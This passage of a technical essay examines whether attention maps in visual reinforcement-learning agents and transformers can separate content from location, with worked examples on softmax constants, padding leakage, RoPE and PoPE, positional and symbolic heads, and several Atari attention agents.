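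Experiments on language models confirm that such constants do not affect a network's output. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, studied the key bias, a vector that a Transformer adds to every key, which shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount. They replaced the key biases of trained models with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5. The models' final hidden states changed by no more than about 0.0001, a difference they attributed to rounding errors. With random key biases, a sentiment classifier kept its accuracy of 96.4%. Random query biases lowered its accuracy to 70.1%, and random value biases lowered it to 49.1%.

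Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, also proves that some bias terms have no effect under a softmax, and considers this mostly a curiosity, with little bearing on a model's size or efficiency. That is fair if only the model's output matters, but the arbitrary values of these terms can still determine the color in a what-where map. Small training runs in the same paper show that an optimizer can also move weights in directions that don't affect the output, so training isn't guaranteed to keep these terms near zero.

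This ambiguity follows from the agent's equations. Mott and colleagues don't discuss it, and it doesn't appear in any of the three reviews that NeurIPS published. It is unclear how much it affects their maps, but anyone with the trained agent could check by averaging each score over the grid. If both averages stayed close to zero, the colors would mean roughly what they appear to mean.

For a single head, comparisons between cells in the same frame remain valid after the constant is added. In the example, the unclipped difference between content and location is 3 in cell 1 and −2 in cell 2, a gap of 5. After the constant is added, the differences are −2 and −7, and the gap is still 5. So if two such cells have different values of $D$, content counts for more, relative to location, in the cell with the higher value. The constant can hide this gap by pushing both cells past the clipping limit,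 but it can't reverse it. It can, however, make a head that is mostly "what" look mostly "where", or the reverse. It can also make comparisons between heads, or between two moments for the same head, unreliable, because each query has its own constant.

### Separate maps for content and location

The simplest remedy is to apply a softmax to each score map separately:

$$A^{\text{what}}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\text{what}_{i,j})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(\text{what}_{i',j'})} \qquad\qquad A^{\text{where}}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\text{where}_{i,j})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(\text{where}_{i',j'})}$$

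In the three-cell example, the content map is (0.909, 0.045, 0.045) and the location map is (0.107, 0.787, 0.107). Adding 5 to every location score changes neither map. Multiplying the two maps cell by cell gives 0.0969, 0.0356 and 0.0048, and dividing these by their sum recovers the attention weights 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The two maps therefore determine the attention map and contain nothing the softmax would discard.

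The content map shows where the head would attend if every cell had the same location score, and the location map shows where it would attend if every cell had the same content score. If location has no influence, the location map is flat. For example, if the location score were 7 everywhere, the location map would be one third in each cell, while the what-where map would be blue throughout.

Meng and colleagues published maps of this kind for their object detector. For each head, they show a spatial map, a content map and a combined map, each with its own softmax. Four of these heads find the four edges of an object, which the detector needs to draw a box around it. Their spatial maps each highlight a band along one edge of the box. Their content maps are more scattered. In a photograph of cows, they highlight similar regions on two cows, and only the combined map singles out the correct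 edge of the correct cow. A single signed picture could not show the candidates that the content map highlights and the location factor then suppresses. Those cells end up with almost no attention, so $C$ would be close to zero and they would be white.

Separate maps take up more room, since a frame with four heads needs eight of them. A researcher who prefers a single signed picture can instead subtract each score map's average over the grid from that map before comparing the two. Cell 1 would then be +1.62 and cell 2 would be −0.60, regardless of any constant added to the location scores.

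Statisticians center the terms of additive models for a similar reason. These models predict an outcome by adding up the effects of individual variables and of their interactions. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out that effects can move between terms without changing any prediction, so the same function can have contradictory explanations. When they used a standard rule to reassign effects among the terms of several trained models, some of the new effects contradicted the original ones. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) subtracts the average from each variable's effect and adds it to the model's overall constant. Attention needs no such constant, since the softmax would discard it.

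Centering requires choosing which average to subtract. In the example, weighting the average by attention instead of counting all cells equally lowers cell 1 from +1.62 to +0.99. The cell is still red, but in a closer case the choice could change the color. The separate softmax maps don't require this choice.

More recent methods for vision Transformers keep the constant out of the comparison in other ways. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits each activation into a global average, an effect of position and a remainder for content, so the constant has its own term. *Parabolic Positional Encoding* (2026) makes attention proportional to a position factor times a content factor. The position factor always equals one at zero distance, so only the content factor could absorb a constant. The paper measures which factor matters more in each head, using only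 the positions that together receive 80% of the attention, and finds that heads specializing in either factor are mostly in the first five layers.

### Tracking in Enduro

Mott and colleagues illustrate the what-where map with ten consecutive frames from Enduro and three of the agent's four heads. The head that scans the horizon has a mixed map at first, which turns to "what" when a car appears and the head begins to track it. The trip-wire head, which attends to the road ahead of the player, is mostly "where", and the head that attends to the player's car and the score is mostly "what".

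The horizon head's change of color is weak evidence on its own, because the query is new at every step and the constant may change with it. The movement of its attention with the car isn't conclusive either, because the agent's memory could predict the car's path and produce a series of location queries along it.

The timing of the attention is more informative. Because the queries don't depend on the current frame, the location scores are fixed before the frame arrives, and the frame can affect the attention map only through the content scores. If a car appears unexpectedly and the head's attention jumps to it in the same frame, the head has selected it by content, regardless of the map's color.

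The trip-wire head attends to a place that moves with the player's car rather than a fixed spot on the screen, so the spatial part of its query has to change as the car moves. Since the query comes from the previous step, the wire lags the car by one step, or four game frames. The agent's memory also has to contain the car's position. This could come from the location channels in the answer of another head, which finds the player's car by its content. In that case, selection by content in one head would guide selection by location in the other. Mott and colleagues did not test this.

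It is also unclear whether the agent needs attention that follows the car. The fixed-query agent's location scores are the same in every frame and can't follow the car, yet it did as well in Enduro as the agent with top-down queries. Either attention that follows the car makes little difference to the game score, or the fixed-query agent used appearance to find the road ahead of the car.

The attention head that focuses on the player's car and the score would be a good case for separate maps, since it could find the score display by its appearance or by its fixed position. A flat location map would show that position played no part, which a red patch on the combined attention map can't establish.

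### Trip-wires and path scanning in other games

Mott and colleagues found trip-wires in many games with balls or projectiles. They report that the agent learns how much time it needs to react and places a spot of attention far enough from the player to leave that much time. In Space Invaders, two such spots follow the player's ship, one on either side. When a bullet crosses one of them, the agent moves the ship the other way.

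In Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to keep a ball in play, the trip-wire forms in two stages. The agent's attention first spreads over the area around the ball. Once the ball passes a certain point, attention narrows to a small area further along its path. When the ball gets there, the agent moves the paddle towards it.

For these two games, the paper's figures are plain attention maps, without the red and blue. They show that the attention is ahead of the ball or beside the ship, but not that the location score put it there. In Breakout, content very probably plays some part in the first stage, since the attention covers the area around a moving ball. The word "trip-wire" also implies that the crossing triggers the action, and the evidence for this in these examples is that the two occur together.

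In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, two maze games seen from above, the attention runs outwards from the player's character along the corridors it could take. Mott and colleagues describe this as scanning possible future paths to check that they are free of enemies, and report that when there is a ghost on a path, the agent produces or takes another one. They observed this behavior in games that need some planning and where screen positions correspond directly to positions in the game world.

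Path scanning seems to require both kinds of selection, because the attention follows the maze layout visible in the image but has to start from the character's position. A content factor that favored open corridors and a location factor that favored the area around the character would together produce this pattern. But a maze's layout stays the same throughout a level, so a network could also learn location queries that trace its corridors. The published maps for these games are consistent with both explanations, and they can't show whether the agent compares the paths before choosing one, as the word "planning" suggests.

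One of the NeurIPS reviewers found the trip-wires interesting and thought they supported the claim that attention makes an agent's behavior easier to interpret. The reviewer also found several of the attention images hard to read and could not play the videos, to which Mott and colleagues refer readers for a better impression of how the attention moves.

Pham and Cangelosi (2025) found that the attention maps are much less tidy in some games. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, they used the agent of Mott and colleagues as a baseline for their own. Their project page, *pay attention to windows*, presents Pong, Road Runner, Space Invaders and Hero as games where the baseline agent's attention corresponds recognizably to objects on the screen. They describe its attention as almost random in Boxing, Ice Hockey, Chopper Command and Crazy Climber, but say it still performs well in all four.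 It did score 743.6% in Boxing and 643.9% in Crazy Climber, but Chopper Command was one of the games at which it failed badly.

Pham and Cangelosi were presenting a rival method, and they judged the maps "almost random" by eye. Even so, the Boxing and Crazy Climber examples suggest that an agent can play well while a human viewer learns very little from its attention maps. Splitting such a map into content and location might reveal some order in it, but Pham and Cangelosi compared only the attention maps. Their own agent has no location score to split off because it computes each cell's weight from the features in that cell alone. The "what" and "where" in their title therefore both refer to a single attention map, which shows an object's position by highlighting it.

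## When content and location can be told apart inside a network

An attention score splits exactly into content and location only if it is the sum of a content term and a location term, the content channels carry no information about position, and the location channels carry none about content. Under these conditions, swapping the contents of two grid cells swaps their content scores and leaves their location scores unchanged.

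Mott and colleagues' agent meets the condition on the sum because it appends the spatial basis to the keys instead of adding it to them. Its location channels are also free of content, since they hold the same numbers in every frame of every game. The separation is weakest in the content channels, because the vision layers can encode position in them.

### How position gets into the features

A car produces much the same features anywhere in the frame, except near the border. A filter at the edge extends partly past the image, so most networks pad the image with zeros. Filters can respond to those zeros, and later layers can pass the response inwards.

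Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in the features of two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152. They froze each network and trained a small probe, a single 3 × 3 convolutional layer without padding, to turn the features into a picture whose brightness changes steadily from left to right. They scored the probe by the rank correlation between its picture and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. On photographs, the probe reached 0.742 with VGG16 and 0.933 with ResNet-152, but only 0.012 when it worked directly from the image. On completely black images, it reached 0.751 and 0.987 with the two networks. A black image is the same everywhere, so the position information can only have come from the borders.

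Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) reported in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that networks can't encode position without padding. Even a shallow network can use its borders to encode position. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), a network with one convolutional layer, followed by a global maximum that discards the layout, classified a patch's location perfectly.

Mott and colleagues don't mention padding, but their 27 × 20 grid implies it. Without padding, 8 × 8 filters moving in steps of four would reduce a 210 × 160 frame to 51 × 39, and 4 × 4 filters moving in steps of two would reduce that to 24 × 18. With the usual padding, the sizes are 53 × 40 and then 27 × 20. The convolutional LSTM must use padding too, since its 3 × 3 filters leave the grid the same size.

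Mott and colleagues may be right that their vision layers can encode position only to a limited extent, since the network has far fewer layers than ResNet-152. But the convolutional LSTM applies its padded filters again at every step, so a signal from the border can travel one cell further inward each time. It can reach the middle of the grid from every side in about a dozen steps.

Anyone with the trained agent could check whether its content scores depend on position by showing it uniform gray frames for a few dozen steps and then comparing the scores across cells. Any differences would have to come from position.

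Leaked position could also affect what the agent reads out. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) explains that position survives when a network averages its features over the whole image because different channels encode it and averaging keeps the channels separate. An attention head's answer is also an average, though a weighted one, so position could appear in its content channels as well as in the 64 channels meant for it.

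### How much of the frame one cell covers

The layer sizes explain why a cell's features can depend on a patch of the current frame 36 pixels wide. Each layer widens the patch by the filter width minus one, multiplied by the spacing of the layer's inputs in pixels:

| Stage | Calculation | Width of patch in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8 | 8 |
| Second convolution | 8 + 3 × 4 | 20 |
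| Convolutional LSTM, current frame | 20 + 2 × 8 | 36 |
| Convolutional LSTM, frame from $k$ steps earlier | 36 + 16$k$ | 52 for $k = 1$, 68 for $k = 2$ |

The cells are eight pixels apart, so a 36-pixel patch extends 14 pixels beyond the cell on each side and covers more than a fifth of the frame's width. A cell in the middle of the grid can depend on the entire frame from 12 steps earlier. These are upper limits, and a trained network may use much less.

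"Content" therefore means the content of a cell's neighborhood. If the player's car is 10 pixels below a cell of bare road, the key in that cell can encode the car. A head could then select "road just ahead of the car" by content alone, and a what-where map would show the trip-wire in red. This would also explain how an agent with fixed queries could attend to the road ahead of a moving car. A head can detect an object by attending to a cell beside it, so the object may have drawn the attention even if the bright spot is next to it.

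A signal from the padding carries information about position in the image, so the content score partly measures location. A wide patch causes a different problem because its image content, though real, may come from somewhere other than the highlighted location.

### Position vectors added to the content

Many newer agents and robot policies use transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each as a vector and applies self-attention to them. As *Transformed CNNs* (2021) describes, such networks usually add a position vector to each patch's vector at the start. The score has the same four terms as in DETR, but two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, first project the querying patch's content and position vectors, $c_q$ and $p_q$, and the other patch's, $c_k$ and $p_k$:

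$$\big(W_Q(c_q+p_q)\big)^{\top}W_K(c_k+p_k) = c_q^{\top}Mc_k + c_q^{\top}Mp_k + p_q^{\top}Mc_k + p_q^{\top}Mp_k$$

where $M = W_Q^{\top}W_K$, and where the usual scaling constant is left out. In a driving game, the term $c_q^{\top}Mc_k$ could make a patch with a car in it attend to other cars, and $p_q^{\top}Mp_k$ could make the bottom center of the frame attend to the horizon. The mixed terms could make a car attend to the horizon, whatever is there ($c_q^{\top}Mp_k$), or make the bottom center attend to cars ($p_q^{\top}Mc_k$).

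The mixed terms can be large. Suppose $M$ leaves vectors unchanged, and take $c_q = (2, 0)$, $p_q = (0, 1)$, $c_k = (1, 2)$ and $p_k = (1, -1)$. The four terms, in the order of the equation, are 2, 2, 2 and −1. The mixed terms add up to 4, and the total score is 5.

A heatmap for a single query doesn't require all four terms to be separate. With the query fixed, they can be regrouped by key:

$$(c_q+p_q)^{\top}M\,c_k + (c_q+p_q)^{\top}M\,p_k$$

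The left part depends on the content of the patch that the head reads, and the right part on that patch's position. Like the split in the agent of Mott and colleagues, this one shows whether a patch receives attention because of its content or its position. It doesn't show whether the querying patch attends to it because of the querying patch's own content or position.

The regrouping also works only in the first layer, and only if the network doesn't rescale the combined vector before projecting it. From the second layer on, each patch's vector is a processed mixture with no separate $c_k$ and $p_k$. *Translution* (2025) argues that a transformer may struggle to recognize the same object in a new place because absolute position becomes part of the features. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) points out that the network has to learn to recognize a pattern separately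 at every position.

*Transformed CNNs* instead leaves the content vectors unchanged and adds a position term to the attention score inside the softmax. That term depends only on the offset between two patches, so the score is again the sum of a content part and a position part. Any position information in the content features weakens this split, and in that paper's networks the features probably contain some because the networks start as convolutional ones.

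### Rotary position embedding

Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe as the dominant method in many leading language models, adds nothing to the content. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to its position in the sequence. Suppose the arrows have lengths $\mu_q$ and $\mu_k$ and start at angles $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$, the query is at position $t$ and the key at position $s$, and each position adds an angle $\theta$. The pair contributes

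$$\mu_q\,\mu_k\cos\big((s-t)\theta + \phi_k - \phi_q\big)$$

to the score. Only the relative position $s - t$ matters, but it is inside the same cosine as the two starting angles, which come from the content. The content of a key therefore changes the distance at which it matches best, which is the entanglement that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues object to.

Their replacement, polar coordinate position embedding (PoPE), uses the content only to set the lengths. Each number in a query or key becomes an arrow of its own, with a function called softplus keeping its length positive, and position alone sets the angle:

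$$\sum_{c=1}^{d} \mu_{q,c}\,\mu_{k,c}\cos\big((s-t)\theta_c + \delta_c\big)$$

The offset $\delta_c$ is learned during training and then stays fixed, whatever the input.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the query arrow has length 1 and angle 0°, and each position adds 30°. In the rotary version, the key for "car" has length 2 and angle 0°, while the key for "truck" has length 2 and angle 60°. In the polar version, the lengths are 2 and 1 and the offset is zero. The scores are:

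| Position of the key | Rotary: car | Rotary: truck | Polar: car | Polar: truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the query | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two places back | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four places back | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The gap between car and truck in the rotary scores goes from +1 to −1 to −2 across the rows. If each score were a content score plus a location score, the gap would be the same in every row. So the scores can't be written as such a sum, and a what-where map of the kind that Mott and colleagues drew can't be computed from them.

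The polar scores aren't sums of a content score and a location score either, since the gap between the car and the truck changes from 1 to 0.5 to −0.5. Each is a product of the two, so the car's score is twice the truck's in every row. In the last row both scores are negative, which puts the car below the truck. With many components turning at different speeds, the total is a sum of products and doesn't reduce to one content score and one location score. PoPE decouples content and location in the narrower sense that content no longer shifts the distance at which a component responds most strongly.

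### The indexing test

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, designed a task that requires both kinds of selection. The network receives a string of 20 to 40 different letters, one letter from that string and a shift between −15 and +15, and has to give the letter at that distance from the named one. If the string ends in MVNlCzXu, the letter is z and the shift is −3, the answer is N. They trained eight-layer transformers on a million examples and report the average accuracy over three training runs:

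| Position encoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Polar (PoPE) | 94.8% |
| Rotary on half the channels | 28.5% |
| ALiBi on half the heads | 27.4% |
| Rotary (RoPE) | 11.2% |
| Learned position vectors | 10.1% |
| Sinusoidal position vectors | 1.9% |

The last figure matches random guessing among the 52 upper- and lower-case letters. The gap between rotary and polar is very large, and the half-channel result suggests that leaving some channels unrotated isn't enough.

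ALiBi did badly on this task even though its score is the sum of a content term and a location term, which rotary and polar scores are not. It probably failed because its location term falls steadily with distance, which can't single out the letter three places to the left. Accuracy on this task therefore doesn't measure how cleanly a score separates content from location.

Rotary embedding might still be able to keep content and location apart, despite its failure here. The networks had a fixed amount of data and training, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues chose a relatively small dataset to test how efficiently they learn. On ordinary English text, the gains over rotary embedding were much smaller. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, fell from 21.55 to 21.33 in their smallest model and from 15.85 to 15.45 in their largest.

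*RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) lists other remedies, which remove the rotation from every component or only from the slowly turning ones. It also notes that PoPE doubles the width of the query-key product.

### Positional and symbolic heads

A different approach is to ignore how a score is built and observe what happens to it when the inputs change places. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, a paper for the ICLR conference of 2026, define two kinds of attention head this way. Let $L(x_j, j)$ be the score that a fixed query gives to the symbol $x_j$ at position $j$. For every reordering $\pi$ of the positions, a head acts

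$$\text{positionally if } L(x_{\pi(j)}, j) = L(x_j, j), \qquad \text{symbolically if } L(x_j, \pi(j)) = L(x_j, j)$$

A positional head gives a place the same score whatever symbol is there, and a symbolic head gives a symbol the same score wherever it is. Each definition describes how a head behaves on a particular input, so the same head can be positional on one text and symbolic on another.

Urrutia and colleagues prove that an attention head can't ignore both content and location unless its attention is uniform. The variance of its scores is at most the average squared change when different symbols take a given place, plus the average squared change when a given symbol moves to different places. Moving one symbol to another's place and then replacing it with the other symbol turns the first symbol's score into the second's. If neither step changes the score much, all the scores must be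 close together.

When the score is additive, replacing the symbol changes only the content score and moving it changes only the location score, so each average measures variation in one of the two. In the earlier example with three cells, the content scores were 3, 0 and 0 and the location scores were 0, 2 and 0. The average squared change is 4 for replacing the symbol and about 1.8 for moving it, so content accounts for more of the variation in this head. Adding 5 to every location score leaves both averages the same, so the comparison doesn't depend on the arbitrary constant that can change the colors of a what-where map.

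They also prove that a transformer with a single head can't return the symbol at a requested position if the head acts symbolically. If the head acts positionally and no further processing follows the attention, the transformer can't look up the number attached to a requested symbol. Finding the *last* occurrence of a symbol requires a head that is neither purely positional nor purely symbolic. Finding "the nearest enemy" in a game seems to require the same kind of mixed head.

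These proofs include constructions with rotary embedding, which are relevant to the argument of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues. If all the keys point in the same direction, their content doesn't affect the angle, so a rotary head is purely positional. A head with no rotation is purely symbolic, and one that combines unrotated and rotated components can find the last occurrence. Rotary embedding therefore makes entanglement possible but not inevitable, and its extent depends on what the network learns.

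### Measuring trained heads by swapping

Real heads are rarely purely positional or purely symbolic, so Urrutia and colleagues turned their definitions into two scores. They gave language models a list of 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person, and then swapped two of the sentences. Suppose a head's average attention to the two positions was 0.8 and 0.1 before the swap. The head has a positional score of 1 if these values stay the same afterwards, and a symbolic score of 1 if they become 0.1 and 0.8. They compared the pairs by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, and gave more weight to swaps between sentences that received very different amounts of attention.

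The scale doesn't start at zero in practice. In the example, the purely positional head still has a symbolic score of about 0.25, because attention weights are never negative. A head with uniform attention has positional and symbolic scores of 1.

In Gemma 2, a Google model with 26 layers of eight heads, heads in early layers were mostly positional and those in late layers mostly symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues also scored each rotary component separately. Components that rotated slowly tended to be symbolic and faster ones positional, but some of the fastest scored high on both, which implies nearly uniform attention. The balance shifted with where the answer sentence appeared, so a single label per head would miss part of its behavior.

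In a follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 12 layers and one head per layer to follow chains of instructions. In one task, numbers gave the distance to jump back, and in the other, the model had to match letters. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become purely positional or purely symbolic. The number task needed both types of head, while the letter task needed only symbolic heads. Trained models could follow the letter chains on much longer inputs.

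### From sequences to image grids

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested text, music and DNA, and Urrutia and colleagues tested text and artificial sequences, so their accuracies and the pattern of early positional and late symbolic layers may not hold for networks that process images. The definitions and the exclusion proof do carry over, because they require only a set of scored items that can change places, such as the 540 cells of the agent's grid.

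Rotary embedding also extends to two dimensions if the angles encode rows and columns. But the rotation depends on the distance between the query and the key, and the queries in Mott and colleagues' agent come from its memory and have no position on the screen. To use rotary attention there, a designer would first have to give each query a position.

*Global Self-Attention Networks for Image Recognition* (2020) describes an image counterpart of a symbolic head: a content layer that does not use position, so shuffling the input pixels shuffles the output in the same way. The network adds this layer's output to that of a separate positional layer, in which each pixel's content determines how strongly it attends to each nearby offset. This corresponds to the mixed term $c_q^{\top}Mp_k$, so a layer described as positional can still depend on content.

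The swapping test is harder to apply to images than to a list of sentences, because exchanging two squares of a game frame can cut through objects and create new edges, which alter the features of the cells around them. An experimenter could avoid this by letting the vision layers process the unaltered frame and then exchanging the image-dependent keys of two cells.

Swapping keys also moves any position information that has leaked into them, so a head that relies on that information looks symbolic. If parts of the frame are swapped instead, the network computes new features and the position signal from the padding stays where it was, so the same head looks more positional. Comparing the two results would give a rough measure of the leak, provided the swapped squares were wide enough to include each cell's surroundings and the swap lasted long enough for the convolutional LSTM to replace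 what it had stored.

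## Other agents with built-in attention

Several other visual agents compute weights over the image as they act, and their designers present pictures of these weights as explanations. The meaning of such a picture depends on whether image content, location, or both can determine where the agent looks. It also depends on what the attention passes to the controller, the part of the network that chooses the action. In the agent of Mott and colleagues, content and location contribute separate terms to the sum that determines where the agent looks, and the controller receives four weighted averages.

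Echchahed and Castro divide attention in visual agents into mask-based and patch-based kinds. A mask is a grid of weights that multiplies the features in each cell but leaves the cells in place, so the controller still receives the layout of the image. Patch-based attention cuts the image into patches, scores them and focuses on the highest-scoring ones.

### Early masks and patches

*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) adds two masks to Rainbow, an agent that estimates how much reward each possible action will bring. Three convolutional layers turn the last four frames into a 7 × 7 grid with 64 numbers per cell. A small network, shared by all cells, converts each cell's numbers into two scores, one for each mask. Where the agent looks therefore depends on the cells' content, apart from any position information that leaks into those numbers.

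Yang and colleagues call the highest-scoring region of each mask a gaze. In Enduro, one gaze followed the player's car while the other moved among the cars farther ahead. When the agent had about 13 cars left to pass, the second gaze shifted to the counter at the bottom of the screen. Shortly before the next race, it moved to the mountains and sky, whose colors at dawn signal that rewards are about to resume.

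The two gazes look like a division of labor, but the controller can't tell them apart. The agent multiplies the feature grid $I$ by each mask, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and adds the results:

$$P_1 \odot I + P_2 \odot I = (P_1 + P_2) \odot I$$

A cell with weights of 0.7 and 0.1 therefore has the same effect as one with weights of 0.4 and 0.4. Only the combined mask can influence the action, although the published pictures show the two gazes separately.

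Nikulin and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, added a similar mask to a standard Atari network, with weights that don't have to sum to one. The agent scored about as well as it did without the mask, which is the "free lunch" in the title, but the pictures of its attention were coarse. A second version, in which each cell covers a smaller part of the frame, produced sharp pictures but lower scores. To fit this version into memory, Nikulin and colleagues had to sum the weighted features over the whole grid, which discards their layout.

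When Nikulin and colleagues added this sum to the coarse version, the average score fell from 5,094 to 1,917 in Enduro and from 624 to 520 in Breakout. They suggest that the agent lost track of positions, such as those of the ball and paddle, and note that Mott and colleagues append a spatial basis before summing. The sum also leaves the network with only about a seventh as many parameters, which may explain part of the drop.

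Nikulin and colleagues also compared their maps with the eye movements of people playing the same games. They conclude that all the models matched human gaze better than chance and that none was clearly the best. Their figures don't fully support the first conclusion, because on one measure, where chance is zero, the sharp version averaged −0.136 in Ms. Pac-Man and −0.230 in Space Invaders. Even a close match would only show that agents and people look at the same places, possibly for different reasons.

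Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built an agent that selects image patches only by their content and passes only their locations to its controller. The agent cuts a 96 × 96 frame into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels and computes a key and a query, of four numbers each, from the colors in each patch. Matching keys with queries determines how each patch's single vote is divided among all the patches, and the agent selects the ten with the highest totals. The keys and queries contain no information about position, so each patch would receive the same total if the patches were shuffled.

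The controller, an LSTM with 16 units, receives the row and column of the center of each of the ten selected patches, 20 numbers in all, but no information about what the patches contain. Because gradients can't pass through the selection of the top ten, Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants and builds on the best. With only 3,667 parameters, the agent averaged 914 points in a car-racing game that counts as solved at 900.

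This agent selects image patches by their content but passes only their locations to its controller, not what they contain. When Tang and colleagues added a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on it. In a shooting game based on Doom, the agent often selected the portrait in the panel at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that it used the portrait as a reference point for judging distances. But the portrait never moves, so the controller could have learned its coordinates without the portrait being selected. The portrait's presence among the ten selected patches may be more informative, since it drops out when ten other patches get more votes.

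In another experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the background of the racing game with random noise and trained a new agent. It selected patches of noise and never the road, yet it averaged 577 points, apparently by steering away from the noise. The selected patches marked where not to drive, and the agent could infer where the road was from the gap between them. Someone who looked only at the map might wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the road.

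### Why a map can miss its object

Pham and Cangelosi's main objection to earlier attention maps is that the bright spots often lie beside the objects they are supposed to mark. They blame overlapping convolutions. Researchers usually draw a map by stretching the small grid of attention weights to the size of the frame, which gives every cell an equal share of the picture. But each cell's features come from a window that is larger than this share and overlaps its neighbors' windows.

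Suppose a frame is 84 pixels wide and a layer slides 8-pixel filters across it in steps of four. The filters fit in 20 positions, so stretching the map to the frame's width makes each cell 84/20 = 4.2 pixels wide. The first cell is drawn over pixels 0 to 4.2, although its features come from pixels 0 to 8. The last cell is drawn over pixels 79.8 to 84, although its features come from pixels 76 to 84.

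Pham and Cangelosi give a formula for the displacement. For filter width $L$, step $S$ and frame width $W$, it applies to a point $l$ pixels from the left edge of the window of cell $m$, with cells counted from zero:

$$D = mS\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+\frac{S-L}{W}}\right) + l\left(1 - \frac{S}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\frac{S-L}{W}}\right)$$

This is the point's true position, $mS + l$, minus the position of the matching point in the stretched cell. In the example, $(S-L)/W$ is −4/84, so the fraction $1/(1+(S-L)/W)$ is 1.05 and the formula reduces to

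$$D = -0.2\,m + 0.475\,l$$

The displacement in pixels is then:

| | Left edge of window ($l = 0$) | Middle ($l = 4$) | Right edge ($l = 8$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cell ($m = 0$) | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Near the center ($m = 10$) | −2.0 | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| Last cell ($m = 19$) | −3.8 | −1.9 | 0 |

A positive number means the map shows the point too far left, and a negative number means too far right. The largest shift is about four pixels. The middles of the windows move towards the nearer edge of the frame, but those near its center hardly move. If the step equals the filter width, $S - L$ is zero, the fraction is 1, and both brackets are zero. The windows then tile the frame exactly as the stretched cells do.

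Overlap causes a second problem, which Pham and Cangelosi call one-to-many. With 8-pixel filters and steps of four pixels, most pixels fall within two windows in each direction, and so within four cells. A small object can light up any or all of these cells.

A four-pixel error is small, but the error grows when several layers overlap. In Yang and colleagues' agent, a cell's features come from a window 36 pixels wide, while a stretched 7 × 7 map shows the cell as a 12-pixel square. For a cell in the corner of the frame, the centers of the window and the square are about 12 pixels apart both horizontally and vertically.

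Pham and Cangelosi believe they are the first to address this problem, but earlier researchers had noticed it. Yang and colleagues call stretched maps "highly inaccurate" for this reason, and use gradients instead to find which pixels affect the highest-scoring cell. Nikulin and colleagues draw each cell's entire window, with brightness proportional to its weight. Both methods put the highlight in the right place, but neither can sharpen a highlight that covers much of the frame. Pham and Cangelosi change the network instead.

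The formula doesn't explain all the shifts they found in Mott and colleagues' agent. They report that in Space Invaders, one head's attention on the enemies was too far to the upper left and another's was too far to the lower left. All the heads share one grid, so stretching displaces a given cell by the same amount in each. The heads were probably attending to different cells near the same enemies, which the one-to-many problem allows.

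### The Interpretable Feature Extractor

Pham and Cangelosi's design, the Interpretable Feature Extractor, has two stages. The first, "Human-Understandable Encoding", computes the mask from windows that don't overlap. Pham and Cangelosi use 3 × 3 filters in steps of three on an 84 × 84 frame, followed by 2 × 2 filters in steps of two. The result is a 14 × 14 grid in which each cell has its own 6 × 6 square of pixels. If $z_i$ is the feature vector of cell $i$, a small network $f_{\text{att}}$ gives the cell a score, a softmax over all 196 cells turns the scores into weights, and each weight multiplies its cell's features:

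$$e_i = f_{\text{att}}(z_i) \qquad \alpha = \operatorname{softmax}(e) \qquad z_i^{\text{masked}} = \alpha_i z_i$$

The second stage, "Agent-Friendly Encoding", applies ordinary overlapping convolutions to the masked grid, so it can combine neighboring cells, which the first stage can't. If a car lies across the border between two squares, the first stage processes each half without information about the other.

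Pham and Cangelosi added the second stage because an agent with only non-overlapping layers learned less well. They attribute this to a loss of "parameter sharing", though a convolution applies the same filters at every position, whether or not its windows overlap. Without overlap, the layer loses information that crosses the borders between squares.

The extractor doesn't need a particular learning algorithm. Pham and Cangelosi tested it mainly in a fast version of Rainbow, which takes four stacked grayscale frames, and also tried it in A3C with an LSTM, which takes one frame at a time. With stacked frames, a moving ball appears in four places, so the mask shows a short trail.

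### Scores on 57 games and on six

Pham and Cangelosi trained their Rainbow agents for 50 million frames per game. In their results table, the median and mean columns are evidently swapped for the 57-game comparison. The table gives the baseline a median of 922.43% and a mean of 139.75%. With that median, the baseline would score 922.43% or more on at least 29 games, and it would have to average about −671% on the other 28 to bring the mean down to 139.75%, which is not credible because random play scores 0%.

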